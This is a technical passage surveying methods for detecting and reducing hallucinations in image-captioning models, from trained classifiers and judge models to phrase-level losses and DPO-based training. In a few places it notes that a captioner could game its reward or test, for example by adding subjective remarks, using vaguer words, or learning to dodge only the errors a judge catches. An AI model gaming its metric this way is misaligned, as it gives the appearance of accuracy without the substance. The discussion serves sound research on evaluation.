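Words that annotators left unmarked count as accurate. This saves time, but any error they overlooked is labelled as accurate. The public version of the dataset has 10,979 training samples and 3,164 test samples, according to *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data* (2024), and its licence excludes commercial use.

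Besides the labour, the main drawback of human labels is that they apply only to the captions people read, so once training changes the captioner, its new captions need new labels. Gunjal and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to label captions. They replaced InstructBLIP's next-token prediction layer with one that predicts a label, and trained the model to give that label at the last token of each sentence or marked segment. They counted a sentence as inaccurate if any part of it was marked inaccurate or unsure. The figures below are percentages.

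| Unit | Labels | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | accurate, inaccurate | 79.2 | 78.4 |
| Sentence | accurate, inaccurate, analysis | 71.4 | 70.8 |
| Segment | accurate, inaccurate | 83.9 | 83.2 |
| Segment | accurate, inaccurate, analysis | 77.2 | 76.9 |

The segment scores are an upper bound because the classifier was given the end of each segment during testing. New captions don't have these boundaries marked, so Gunjal and colleagues could use only the sentence classifiers on them.

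The two-label classifier, which counts analysis as accurate, gives very high scores to subjective remarks, so a captioner trained on its scores could raise them by commenting on the atmosphere instead of describing the picture. The three-label classifier largely avoids this problem and separates accurate from inaccurate text about as well as the two-label one.

Gunjal and colleagues tested the three-label classifier by having it pick the best of 64 InstructBLIP captions for each image. People checked the chosen captions for 50 new images and found that, excluding analysis, the share of inaccurate words fell from 29 to 13 percent. With 16 captions to choose from, the share fell from 52 to 29 percent for mPLUG-Owl and from 19.5 to 16.6 percent for LLaVA, although the classifier had been trained only on InstructBLIP's captions. Labels from one captioner can therefore help with another, but in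 this small test they helped the most accurate one least. Gunjal and colleagues also fine-tuned InstructBLIP directly on the marked segments, using a variant of DPO.

Later detectors needed fewer human annotators. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) describes one that learned from images, model responses and feedback written by GPT. The feedback included a severity rating for each error, so training could put more weight on the serious ones.

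### A judge that checks each claim

A judge model can label captions without further training. The developer splits a caption into claims and asks the judge whether the image supports each one. This method works on any image and covers colours, counts, positions and text as well as objects.

Such judges have become practical only recently. In 2023, Gunjal and colleagues decided against using GPT-4 because its public interface did not yet accept images. Other researchers gave it captions and object positions as text instead, but Gunjal and colleagues examined the results and found that GPT-4 often missed hallucinations and penalised correct statements.

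Most of the computation now goes into answering the questions, because there are so many. Five captions for each of 1,000 images, with 20 claims per caption, require 100,000 answers. RLAIF-V, a method that checks claims with a large open model, took about 66 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors to generate and score its 22,000 training examples, or 3 hours per 1,000, according to a figure cited in *IRIS* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

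A judge is also a vision-language model, so it can share the captioner's biases. On the HalluScope questions of Khayatan and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B failed to reject 15 percent of the absent objects that would be plausible in the scene, but only 3 percent of the unrelated ones. Captioners tend to hallucinate plausible objects, so a judge's accuracy on random objects will overstate how well it finds real hallucinations.

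### The captioner's own confidence

Another approach is to look for signs of error in the captioner itself. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, split a model's captions into phrases, then gave the model each phrase with the image and asked whether the phrase was grounded or hallucinated. They used the model's probabilities for the two answers as a noisy label. To collect enough errors, they also generated captions from images with added noise and with prompts that invite speculation.

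They then trained a small classifier on these labels, giving confident ones more weight. It started from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. On M-HalDetect its accuracy was 72.0 percent, compared with 68.9 percent for CLIP without this training. The gain is modest, and the figures behind it are hard to interpret. The share of positive test items can be calculated from a classifier's accuracy, precision and recall, and it comes to 82, 75 and 45 percent for the three classifiers compared, although the test set should be the same. Zhang and colleagues use the classifier to steer generation without changing the captioner's weights, but the same labels could also be used for fine-tuning.

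In IRIS, Li and colleagues do not ask the captioner anything. They compare the probabilities that two successive versions of it give to the same caption. Let π be the current captioner, π′ the version before it, and |y| the number of tokens in caption y. Then

r_image = (1/|y|) × log [π(y | image, prompt) / π′(y | image, prompt)]

measures how much the latest round of training raised the caption's probability. A second value, r_text, is the same quantity without the image. The score is

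S = r_image − γ × max(0, r_text − r_image),

with γ = 0.7. The second term lowers the score of a caption that gained more without the image than with it, which suggests that the caption relies on language habits. For example, suppose that caption A has an r_image of 0.10 and an r_text of 0.30, and caption B has 0.08 and 0.05. Caption A scores 0.10 − 0.7 × 0.20 = −0.04 and caption B scores 0.08, so B wins despite its lower r_image. The captioner writes five responses to each prompt, and those with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair.

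Writing and scoring the responses for 5,700 prompts took only 1.5 hours on eight Nvidia H20 processors, or 0.26 hours per 1,000 prompts. That rate is 11.5 times faster than RLAIF-V's, although the hardware differs. Li and colleagues also report a time saving of about 40 times, but that seems to compare the total times for datasets of different sizes.

However, the score ranks whole responses and does not locate individual errors. If all five captions mention a chair that isn't in the image, the pair contains no information about that error. This may be common, since most hallucinations in Zheng and colleagues' experiment recurred across different prompts.

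The method also uses human labels. Before the first round, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the captioner on 5,700 samples from RLHF-V, a dataset of human corrections. When the score's ranking clearly conflicts with one of these corrections, the correction replaces the preferred response.

The evidence that the score detects hallucinations is indirect, because it comes from captioners trained on the resulting pairs. Li and colleagues trained captioners with three versions of the score and compared their CHAIR-s on Object HalBench. After one round, it was 17.9 percent with r_text alone, 18.3 percent with r_image alone and 17.3 percent with the full score. Since r_text ignores the image and did about as well as the others, using the image in the ranking explains little of the first round's improvement. After two rounds, the figures were 15.2, 14.1 and 8.6 percent, which favours the full score,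 though the benchmark has only 300 prompts.

### How much text a label covers

A label can apply to a token, a phrase, a sentence or a whole caption. For example, the sentence "A man in a red jacket sits beside a brown dog" might describe an image in which the jacket is blue.

| Unit | Text that the label marks as wrong |
|---|---|
| Token | "red" |
| Phrase | "in a red jacket" |
| Sentence | all eleven words, including four correct claims |
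| Caption | this sentence and all the others |

Labeling larger units puts more correct text under a negative label. Suppose that 15 percent of claims are false, errors are independent, each sentence has four claims, and each caption has 20. Then 48 percent of sentences contain an error, and 69 percent of the claims in those sentences are true. An error appears in 96 percent of captions, so a caption-level label hardly distinguishes between them. Real errors cluster, so these figures are somewhat too high.

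Some datasets label an entire response as hallucinated if any segment of it is. *ZINA* (2025) reports that MHaluBench, a test set for hallucination detectors, does this. A caption-level label is more useful when it compares two captions of the same image, because the one with fewer errors can be marked as better even if neither is perfect.

Gunjal and colleagues found that few of InstructBLIP's sentences were only partly inaccurate, so converting segment labels to sentence labels added little noise. The conversion would add more noise for a captioner that puts several details in each sentence.

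Small units can be hard to match to tokens in the caption. A claim such as "the jacket is red" is easy to check, but those words do not appear in the caption, so a person or program must trace the claim back to the right tokens. A wrong relation may span several words, such as "on top of". An omission has no tokens to mark, so labels on the text alone cannot teach a captioner to mention what it left out.

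The position of an error within a phrase may matter too. In LLaVA-1.5's captions of 500 COCO images, Zhang and colleagues found that the hallucination rate peaked at the beginning of each phrase. This suggests that the first words often commit the captioner to the error. If so, labeling the whole phrase applies part of the training signal to words that merely follow from the error. Their measure builds on CHAIR, so it does not show whether other kinds of error follow the same pattern.

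### Why false alarms matter

Suppose a captioner makes 1,000 claims, 150 of them false, and a detector flags 80 percent of the false claims and 10 percent of the true ones. The detector then flags 120 false claims and 85 true ones, so about 41 percent of the claims it flags are true.

The detector's overall accuracy of 88.5 percent is misleading because most claims are true. A detector that never flagged anything would be 85 percent accurate.

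In general, if a share p of claims is false, the detector catches a share c of them, and it flags a share f of true claims, then the share of flagged claims that are true is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp].

The table shows how this share changes when one number changes at a time.

| False claims | Caught | True claims flagged | Flagged claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80% | 10% | 41% |
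| 15% | 95% | 10% | 37% |
| 15% | 80% | 2% | 12% |
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 70% |

Reducing the detector's false alarms helps a great deal, while catching more errors barely helps. In the last row, training has cut the captioner's false claims to a third of their earlier number, and the same detector is now wrong about most of what it flags. A detector that is good enough for the first round of training may therefore be too inaccurate for the second.

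A captioner trained on such labels learns to leave out true details along with false ones, especially details that the detector has trouble recognizing. One remedy is to require two detectors to agree before flagging a claim. If both had the rates in the first row and made independent mistakes, together they would catch 64 percent of false claims and flag 1 percent of true ones, and only 8 percent of the flagged claims would be true. Two vision-language models are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

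Doubtful cases also need a rule. Gunjal and colleagues counted sentences with an "unsure" segment as inaccurate, while the evaluation in *ClaimDiff-RL* does not count a claim as a hallucination if the image neither confirms nor contradicts it. The second rule allows more guesses but better preserves coverage. A third option is to leave such claims out of training.

### Training with detected objects

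Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the source of an object list affects the trained captioner. They fine-tuned InstructBLIP with a reward that compares the objects in a caption with those on the list, which came from one of three sources. All figures are percentages.

| Source of the list | CHAIR-i | CHAIR-s |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25.8 | 59.1 |
| YOLOv8x | 7.8 | 25.5 |
| YOLOv11x | 7.8 | 22.3 |
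| COCO's annotations | 6.8 | 17.8 |

Imperfect lists gave most of the benefit. The drop in CHAIR-s was 89 percent as large with YOLOv11x as with COCO's annotations, and 81 percent as large with YOLOv8x. This is encouraging for developers whose images have no annotations.

Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that a more accurate detector gives a better captioner, but the evidence for this is weak. The two detectors' mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, differs by only 0.8 points (54.7 against 53.9), and the resulting captioners have the same CHAIR-i. Each captioner comes from a single training run, so chance could account for the 3.2-point gap in CHAIR-s.

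Comparing captions with COCO's annotations has a different weakness, because CHAIR also uses those annotations to decide which objects are present. Training on them teaches the captioner what the test counts as present, even where the annotators missed something. Nguyen and colleagues report only CHAIR scores for the detector-trained captioners, but the harm from missed objects would show up mainly in coverage. Both detectors and the test cover only the same 80 categories, which don't include statues, so an invented statue would affect neither the reward nor the score.

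### Checking a judge against people and another judge

*ClaimDiff-RL* uses Gemini-3-Pro-Preview to find hallucinations and omissions in captions, for both the training reward and evaluation. Three experts checked about 300 of the model's labels, from about 100 captions, and found 87 percent correct. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more here because labels from the same caption are related.

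If the figure holds for hallucinations alone, about 13 percent of the judge's flags are wrong, far fewer than the 41 percent in the example above. But the experts checked the labels the judge had produced, so the audit does not show how many errors the judge missed.

A second experiment suggests that it can miss many. On the 160 test images, the judge normally has a human-written reference to compare with. Without it, the judge found fewer problems in the same captions:

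| | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations per caption | 1.52 | 0.97 |
| Omissions per caption | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Captions with a hallucination | 111 | 77 |

The reference seems to help by showing the judge which details to check. Some of the difference may come from the instructions, which also changed, and nobody checked whether all the additional errors were real. Still, without references, the judge will probably overlook more errors, especially omissions.

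*ClaimDiff-RL* also compares Gemini's counts with GPT-5.2's on 480 captions from three captioners. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two judges order the captions, was 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for omissions. Without references, it fell to 0.38 and 0.28. With agreement this weak, the choice of judge can change which of two captions looks better, even if both judges give similar averages over many images.

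For hallucinations, the two judges agreed more about the captioner before reinforcement learning (a correlation of 0.65) than about the two versions trained with Gemini's feedback (0.45 and 0.46). *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes this to subtler errors in the improved captions. Captions with fewer errors are also harder to rank, which alone would lower the correlation. Or training may have taught the captioners to avoid the errors that Gemini detects and keep those it misses. To tell these explanations apart, people would have to check the trained captioners' outputs independently, including the claims that Gemini accepted.

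## Training on corrected captions and marked phrases

The simplest way to use error labels is to correct the captions and train the captioner on the corrected versions. If the labels mark individual phrases, training can also lower the probability of those phrases directly. Neither approach requires reinforcement learning or human rankings of whole captions.

### Imitating a corrected caption

Supervised fine-tuning applies the captioner's original training objective to the corrected caption. With π for the captioner and c₁ to c_K for the caption's tokens, training minimises

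L_SFT = −(1/K) × the sum over k of log π(cₖ | image, prompt, c₁ … cₖ₋₁).

This loss makes the false phrase less likely only indirectly, because the phrase does not appear in it. If the correction changes "a man in a red jacket" to "a man in a blue jacket", training raises the probability of "blue" after "a man in a". Since the probabilities add up to 1, "red" becomes less likely, but only along with many other words.

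The effect is even weaker when the correction deletes something. Suppose the captioner wrote "In the background, a chairlift carries skiers" and the corrected caption leaves that sentence out. Training then makes the captioner less likely to begin the sentence, but the corrected caption doesn't show what should follow "In the background, a". If the captioner writes those words again, it may well continue with "chairlift".

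Experiments with this approach have had mixed results. In *Hal-Eval* (2024), LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated less and did better on most general benchmarks when trained on its usual instruction data plus a set called Hal-Data 130K. The added data may have helped in ways unrelated to hallucination, but more training on ordinary data doesn't seem to be enough to reduce it. When Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, continued training LLaVA-1.5 on its original instruction data, the model's CHAIR scores fluctuated around their starting level.

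In *EFUF*, Xing, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained an older captioner, MiniGPT-4, on its own captions, using only those that an automatic check rated as mostly correct. CHAIR-s fell only from 45.9 to 44.1 percent, and CHAIR-i rose from 23.2 to 29.8 percent. Human reviewers found hallucinations in 58 percent of responses, compared with 69 percent before training. The percentages from the human review are all whole numbers, which suggests a sample of about 100 responses, so the 11-point drop could be due to chance.

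### Changing which objects appear together

An early method altered the training captions to weaken the link between objects that usually appear together. In *Let there be a clock on the beach*, Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) worked with UpDown and AoA, two captioners that predate today's vision-language models. They gave each captioner a list of the objects in the image as an extra input. Then they replaced objects in the captions and made the same change in the list, but left the image unchanged. For example, "a person is playing with a dog" might become "a fork is playing with a dog". They removed adjectives before replacing objects, because a "cute little boy" would otherwise become a "cute little broccoli".

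The most effective way to choose the new object was to favour objects that had rarely appeared with the other object in the caption, and to update these co-occurrence counts after every replacement. Each training step randomly used either the original or the altered caption.

| Captioner | Change | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | none | 10.1 | 6.9 |
| UpDown | object list | 6.4 | 4.1 |
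| UpDown | object list and altered captions | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| AoA | none | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| AoA | object list | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| AoA | object list and altered captions | 6.2 | 3.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the object list. On 5,000 test images, the further half-point drop for UpDown is within the margin of error for separate samples. UpDown's CIDEr score rose from 108.4 to 110.7 with both changes.

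Training on altered captions also made the captioner rely more on the object list than on the image. When Biten and colleagues removed the visual input, UpDown's CHAIR-s rose to 35.8 percent if it had been trained with the list but without altered captions, and to only 20.2 percent if it had been trained with both. The captioner therefore needs an object detector whenever it runs, and the detector's mistakes can carry over into the caption. With perfect object lists, CHAIR-s was 3.6 percent for UpDown and 2.7 percent for AoA.

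### A separate model that revises captions

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) introduces LURE, a method that trains a second vision-language model to correct a captioning model's output. The training data starts as correct captions, to which GPT-3.5 adds plausible objects that aren't in the image. Software then replaces objects that the captioning model gave a low probability, and objects near the end of the caption, with a placeholder that means "I don't know". The second model, called the reviser, learns to recover the correct caption from the image and the altered text.

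When the system runs, the captioner writes a caption, software inserts the placeholders, and the reviser rewrites the text. Like other editing methods, LURE leaves the captioner unchanged, so the captioner keeps making the same errors. But the reviser can work with different captioners. A developer could also use the revised captions for supervised fine-tuning of the captioner, which would remove the need for the reviser.

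Nguyen and colleagues list CHAIR-s and CHAIR-i scores of 21.0 and 5.1 percent for InstructBLIP with LURE, compared with 59.1 and 25.8 percent for InstructBLIP alone. They took LURE's scores from earlier work and don't report its coverage, so some of the difference may come from the reviser deleting mentions of real objects.

### Lowering the probability of marked phrases

Gunjal and colleagues labeled segments of InstructBLIP's own captions as accurate, inaccurate or analysis. Their training method, fine-grained DPO (FDPO), acts on each segment separately. Standard DPO compares a better and a worse caption of the same image, but FDPO needs only one caption with labeled segments.

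Let y be a segment and x everything before it, including the image, the prompt and the earlier part of the caption. The method compares the captioner π with its frozen original π_ref:

r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The value r is 0 at the start, positive if training has made the segment more likely, and negative if it has made it less likely. With σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), the loss is

- −log σ(βr) for an accurate segment
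- −log σ(−βr) for an inaccurate segment

and training ignores all other segments. Gunjal and colleagues set β to 0.5. Minimising the loss raises r for accurate segments and lowers it for inaccurate ones. The pressure weakens as it succeeds: once an inaccurate segment is a fiftieth as likely as it was at first, the pressure on r is about a quarter of its initial strength.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, FDPO trains the captioner at the point where it made the mistake. If the captioner wrote "In the background, a chairlift", FDPO makes "chairlift" less likely after "In the background, a". However, the loss doesn't specify a replacement for the marked phrase. Making "red" less likely could make either the correct "blue" or the equally wrong "green" more likely.

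Training used captions of 3,200 COCO images and updated only part of InstructBLIP. Human raters then checked captions of 50 other images. Not counting subjective analysis, they judged 29 percent of the original model's words inaccurate, compared with 17 percent of the fine-tuned model's. Both models always picked the most probable token. The fine-tuned model did about as well as using a trained classifier to pick the best of 16 captions, which left 18 percent inaccurate, and it needs to generate only one caption per image.

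Penalising analysis as well removed the benefit, with 30 percent of the words inaccurate, or 42 percent with random sampling. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends a caption with a subjective remark. Making that remark less likely would also make the model less likely to end the caption, so it would write a longer one and continue after running out of accurate things to describe.

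They measured accuracy but not coverage, and noticed that the new captions were slightly more generic. A captioner could lower its error rate by writing "a vehicle" instead of guessing the type, which would count as an improvement on this test.

### Unlearning false objects

EFUF applies a more direct penalty and needs no human labels for training. Xing and colleagues used CLIP to compare each object in a caption with many small windows of the image, and kept the highest score. They had checked 200 captions by hand to find safe cut-offs. At most 1.6 percent of the objects that scored above 32 were hallucinated, and at most 2.3 percent of those below 23 were real. Training on phrases leaves out objects that score between such cut-offs, which avoids most false alarms but also misses many errors.

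For each selected object, the method takes the part of the sentence around it, up to the nearest punctuation marks, and discards the text that follows. The total loss is

L = L_pos + λ₁L_neg + λ₂L_sent.

L_pos is the ordinary supervised loss on parts of captions that mention a real object. L_neg is the same loss with its sign reversed, applied to parts that mention a hallucinated object, so minimising it makes the model less likely to generate that text. Researchers call training with a reversed loss unlearning. L_sent is the ordinary loss on whole captions with a high average CLIP score.

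The reversed loss has no lower limit. In FDPO, the pressure to lower a token's probability fades as that probability approaches zero, but with the reversed loss it does not. Without L_sent, MiniGPT-4's CHAIR-s fell to 36.1 percent, but its text broke into incoherent fragments, and its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under another language model, rose by 27 percent. With all three terms, CHAIR-s was 38.9 percent and the text was as fluent as before.

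On LLaVA, the full method lowered CHAIR-s from 52.8 to 41.9 percent, and the share of responses in which people found a hallucination from 42 to 24 percent. CHAIR-s also fell on the other captioners, by 10 points for ShareGPT4V and 31 for mPLUG-Owl. GPT-4's ratings of the captions' informativeness changed by less than 2 points on every model. The captions also became more similar to COCO's reference captions, but those are short, so shortening the output could also increase the similarity. The comparison does not include object recall.

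For MiniGPT-4, training took 3 hours on one A100 processor. Xing and colleagues give training times of 8 to 16 hours for DPO methods and about 20 hours for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Contrasting a false phrase with the correct one

Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment*, give the captioner both the false phrase and its correction. They call the trained models HALVA. Gemini Vision Pro wrote correct responses to prompts about Visual Genome images, using the dataset's annotations. The researchers then made false versions by replacing some phrases with plausible alternatives, so "A young man in a white shirt" became "A young woman in a black dress". They took the alternatives from objects that often appear together in a large dataset, or from a language model. The final set had 21,500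 examples, including some yes/no questions.

Let P_c be the probability of a correct phrase, such as "white shirt", and P_h that of the false phrase that replaces it. The loss for the two is

L_a = −log [P_c / (P_c + P_h)],

averaged over all replaced phrases. If P_c is 0.3 and P_h is 0.5, the loss is 0.98. If training changes them to 0.6 and 0.1, it falls to 0.15. But probabilities of 0.06 and 0.01 would give the same 0.15, because only their ratio matters. The loss can therefore fall even if both phrases become less likely. To prevent this kind of drift, Sarkar and colleagues added a KL penalty, calculated on a set of reference responses.

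They also tested the captioner that Yue and colleagues had trained to stop earlier, a method described below. Both models start from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Cover is AMBER's score for the share of objects described, and Hal is its score for the share of captions that mention an absent object. All figures except length are percentages.

| Captioner | CHAIR-s | Length compared with original | Cover | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
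| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0 | 100% | 51.0 | 36.4 |
| HALVA | 41.4 | 92% | 53.0 | 32.2 |
| Trained to stop earlier | 40.2 | 79% | 49.1 | 22.7 |

HALVA seems to reduce errors without losing coverage. Its 2-point gain in Cover over the original model is uncertain, because Sarkar and colleagues took the original's score from another paper. They measured the two fine-tuned models themselves, so the difference of almost 4 points between them is more reliable.

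The benefit was smaller for larger captioners. CHAIR-s fell from 47.2 to 45.4 percent on LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 33.0 to 30.0 percent on VILA-1.5-13B. Both changes are within the margin of error for the usual 500 images.

HALVA's false phrases are plausible errors, but not necessarily ones the captioner makes. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) compared these two kinds of error in video captioning. Training against false captions that reflected the model's own tendencies worked better than training against false captions written by GPT-4o, and better than supervised fine-tuning. If this holds for still images, combining HALVA's loss with the captioner's own marked errors should improve on the published results.

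The published scores do not show which of these phrase-based methods is best, because papers can report different results for the same model. Two groups tested the released model of HA-DPO, a method that trains on caption pairs. Xing and colleagues found almost no change in CHAIR-s (52.8 to 52.3 percent), while Sarkar and colleagues reported a drop from 50.0 to 38.2 percent.

### Training the captioner to stop earlier

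Yue and colleagues' method uses no error labels. It addresses one cause of late hallucinations, which is that training captions often contain details the captioner cannot recognise. Wherever such a caption continues after a full stop, ordinary training makes the end marker less likely, so the captioner learns to keep writing even after it has described everything it can recognise.

Their experiments suggest that the captioner can usefully estimate whether a caption is complete. Adding noise to the image, which leaves less to describe, made the end marker more likely. Adding a second image or hiding part of the text already written made it less likely.

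Their training method keeps this signal by leaving the end marker out of the calculation wherever the reference caption continues. If z_w is the captioner's raw score for token w, the probability used in training becomes

p(w) = exp(z_w) / the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j except the end marker.

Suppose the captioner, after a full stop, gives the end marker a probability of 40 percent and "The" 30 percent, and the reference continues with "The". Ordinary training would lower the end marker's score. The modified version leaves the end marker out of the calculation, so "The" has a probability of 0.3/0.6, or 50 percent. Training then raises that probability without directly lowering the end marker's score. Where the reference ends, training works as usual.

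One pass of training on 23,000 detailed captions lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-s from 50.0 to 40.2 percent and its recall from 77.1 to 75.7 percent. With the full set of 150,000 instructions, CHAIR-s fell to 36.8 percent and recall to 74.3 percent. This was a better trade-off than cutting captions short or adding a length penalty during generation. MiniGPT-v2 lost no recall, but the original LLaVA's recall fell from 64.8 to 57.1 percent. Yue and colleagues regard the lost recall as mostly uncertain guesses, but those guesses were correct, because recall counts only objects that are in the image. Sarkar and colleagues also found that the LLaVA-1.5 version did worse on general question-answering tests.

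Stopping earlier is also a useful baseline for other methods. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) raised the end marker's score in an untrained captioner until its recall matched that of three captioners trained on preference pairs. This reproduced 58 to 86 percent of their improvement in CHAIR-i. Matching only their caption length reproduced at most 22 percent on the development images, which supports the idea that the end marker carries information about when to stop.

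Stopping earlier does not explain every improvement. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes a method that halved caption length and reduced CHAIR-s by 58 percent with a 128-token limit. With a 64-token limit, which truncated many of the original model's captions, the reduction was still 23 percent.

### When this cheaper route is enough

Phrase-level training is a reasonable first choice when most errors are invented objects or wrong attributes and the labels rarely mark correct phrases as errors. A loss that includes the correct phrase and a KL penalty, as in HALVA, has the best evidence of preserving coverage. Supervised fine-tuning is simpler and suits developers who already have good corrected captions, but the evidence that it removes specific errors is weaker.

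These methods are less suitable when the captioner leaves out too much, because an omission has no phrase to mark. Supervised fine-tuning on fuller captions can add missing content, but if the captioner cannot detect those details, it may learn to guess. Each further round of phrase-level training would need new labels, and Gunjal and colleagues ran only one round.

It is also unclear how much these methods would help current captioners. The phrase-based experiments on still images used models from 2024 or earlier, which had many obvious errors to remove.

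A developer can check whether training was worthwhile by raising the end marker's score in the original captioner until its recall matches the fine-tuned captioner's. If the original then hallucinates no more than the fine-tuned one, adjusting that score would have achieved the same result without training.

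## Training on pairs of better and worse captions

Preference training uses pairs of captions for the same image, with the better caption labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Unlike training on marked phrases, it doesn't require labels that locate each error. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues designed it for text-only language models as a replacement for reinforcement learning in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO needs no separate reward model, and the captioning model doesn't have to write new captions during training.

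### From a reward to a loss

Let x be the image and prompt together, y a caption, and R(x, y) a reward that is higher for better captions. Let π_θ be the policy and π_ref the frozen reference model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

average of R(x, y) − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over images and the captions that the policy writes for them, and β is the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues turn this goal into a loss on caption pairs in four steps:

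1. **Write down the best policy.** The policy that maximises the expression above is π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x). It starts from the reference model's probabilities and scales up those of captions with a high reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible caption, so calculating it is impractical.
2. **Solve for the reward.** Rearranging gives R(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).
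3. **Compare two captions.** The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise comparisons, sets the probability that caption y_w beats caption y_l at σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Both captions belong to the same x, so the term with Z(x) cancels.
4. **Train the policy.** Put π_θ in place of the unknown π*, and minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen caption wins.

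Let r_w = log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] for the chosen caption, and let r_l be the same ratio for the rejected one. The loss for one pair is then

L_DPO = −log σ(β(r_w − r_l)).

The margin is β(r_w − r_l). Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so r_w, r_l and the margin are all 0, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

Each training step pushes the chosen caption's probability up and the rejected caption's down, with a strength proportional to σ(−margin). This factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.05 at a margin of 3, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this factor.

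A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. In the formula for the best policy, if one caption's reward is higher than another's by 1, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e^(1/β) times what it is under the reference model. This factor is about 7 at β = 0.5 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. In the loss, a margin of 0.5 requires r_w to exceed r_l by 1 at β = 0.5 and by 5 at β = 0.1.

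### Two ways to reach the same loss

Captions A and C of the invented photo name the same four real objects, but A adds a clock and a car that are not in the photo. C is the chosen caption, A is the rejected one, and β is 0.1. The table compares two possible results of training.

| | Before training | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability ratio of C | 0 | +2 | −4 |
| Log-probability ratio of A | 0 | −3 | −9 |
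| Probability of C | unchanged | 7.4 times as high | 55 times lower |
| Probability of A | unchanged | 20 times lower | 8,100 times lower |
| Margin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the ratios, a weakness it shares with the phrase loss in HALVA. In result 2, the good and bad captions have both lost probability to other captions. Those other captions may describe the scene correctly in slightly different words or contain new errors, and the pair doesn't determine which.

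A log ratio of −4 can be a small change, because it sums the changes for all the tokens in the caption. In a caption of 100 tokens, each token is on average about 4 percent less likely, which may not change what the captioner writes. The same drop does more harm if it is concentrated on the few words that name objects.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in text-only models in *Unintentional Unalignment* and called it likelihood displacement. In their simplest experiment, which used a single prompt and one-word answers, they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes". The probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39 at its lowest, and some of the lost probability went to "No" and "Never". Larger training sets did not prevent the problem. After preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

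Their analysis traces the effect to pairs whose two responses are similar in the model's internal representation. This is a problem for captioning, where the two captions in a useful pair often share most of their content and differ in one or two objects. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes the effect to similarity, and found that both responses lose probability on held-out test data as well as on the training pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives that a small training step raises a response's probability only when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance that the current policy implies. If a response really wins 90 percent of its comparisons and the policy already implies 95 percent, the next step makes that response less likely.

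One guard is to add the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen caption, which keeps pushing its probability up. HA-DPO includes a term of this kind. Another is the anchor in *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), whose experiments also showed chosen responses losing probability in vision-language models. The anchor adds

L_anchor = −log σ(βr_w − δ),

with δ = 0 by default. For result 1 this is 0.598, and for result 2 it is 0.913, so the total loss now favours the result in which C became more likely. Unlike the supervised term, the anchor loses much of its force once the chosen caption is well above its original probability.

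Developers can also remove the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues drop the pairs whose two responses have the most similar internal representations in the model. In their refusal experiment, this worked better than adding a supervised term. It is less attractive for captions, because the most similar pairs tend to be those that isolate a single error. Whichever safeguard is used, the average r_w on held-out pairs is worth tracking during training, because developers cannot tell from the loss alone whether good captions are becoming less likely.

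### A complete recipe: CHAIR-DPO

Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, combined DPO with the CHAIR measure and an object detector. They call the method CHAIR-DPO and tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-MORE-8B, a similar captioner with a newer language model. The recipe has six steps:

1. **Sample.** Take image conversations from LLaVA-Instruct-665k, a public training set, and cut each one off at a random turn. Discard the reference answer and have the captioner write two answers of its own, at a temperature of 0.7 so that they differ.
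2. **Detect.** Run DETR, an object detector, to list which of COCO's object categories are in the image.
3. **Score.** Compute CHAIR-i for each answer, using CHAIR's synonym list and counting every mention of an object.
4. **Choose.** Mark the answer with the lower score as chosen and the other as rejected. Discard the pair if the scores are equal.
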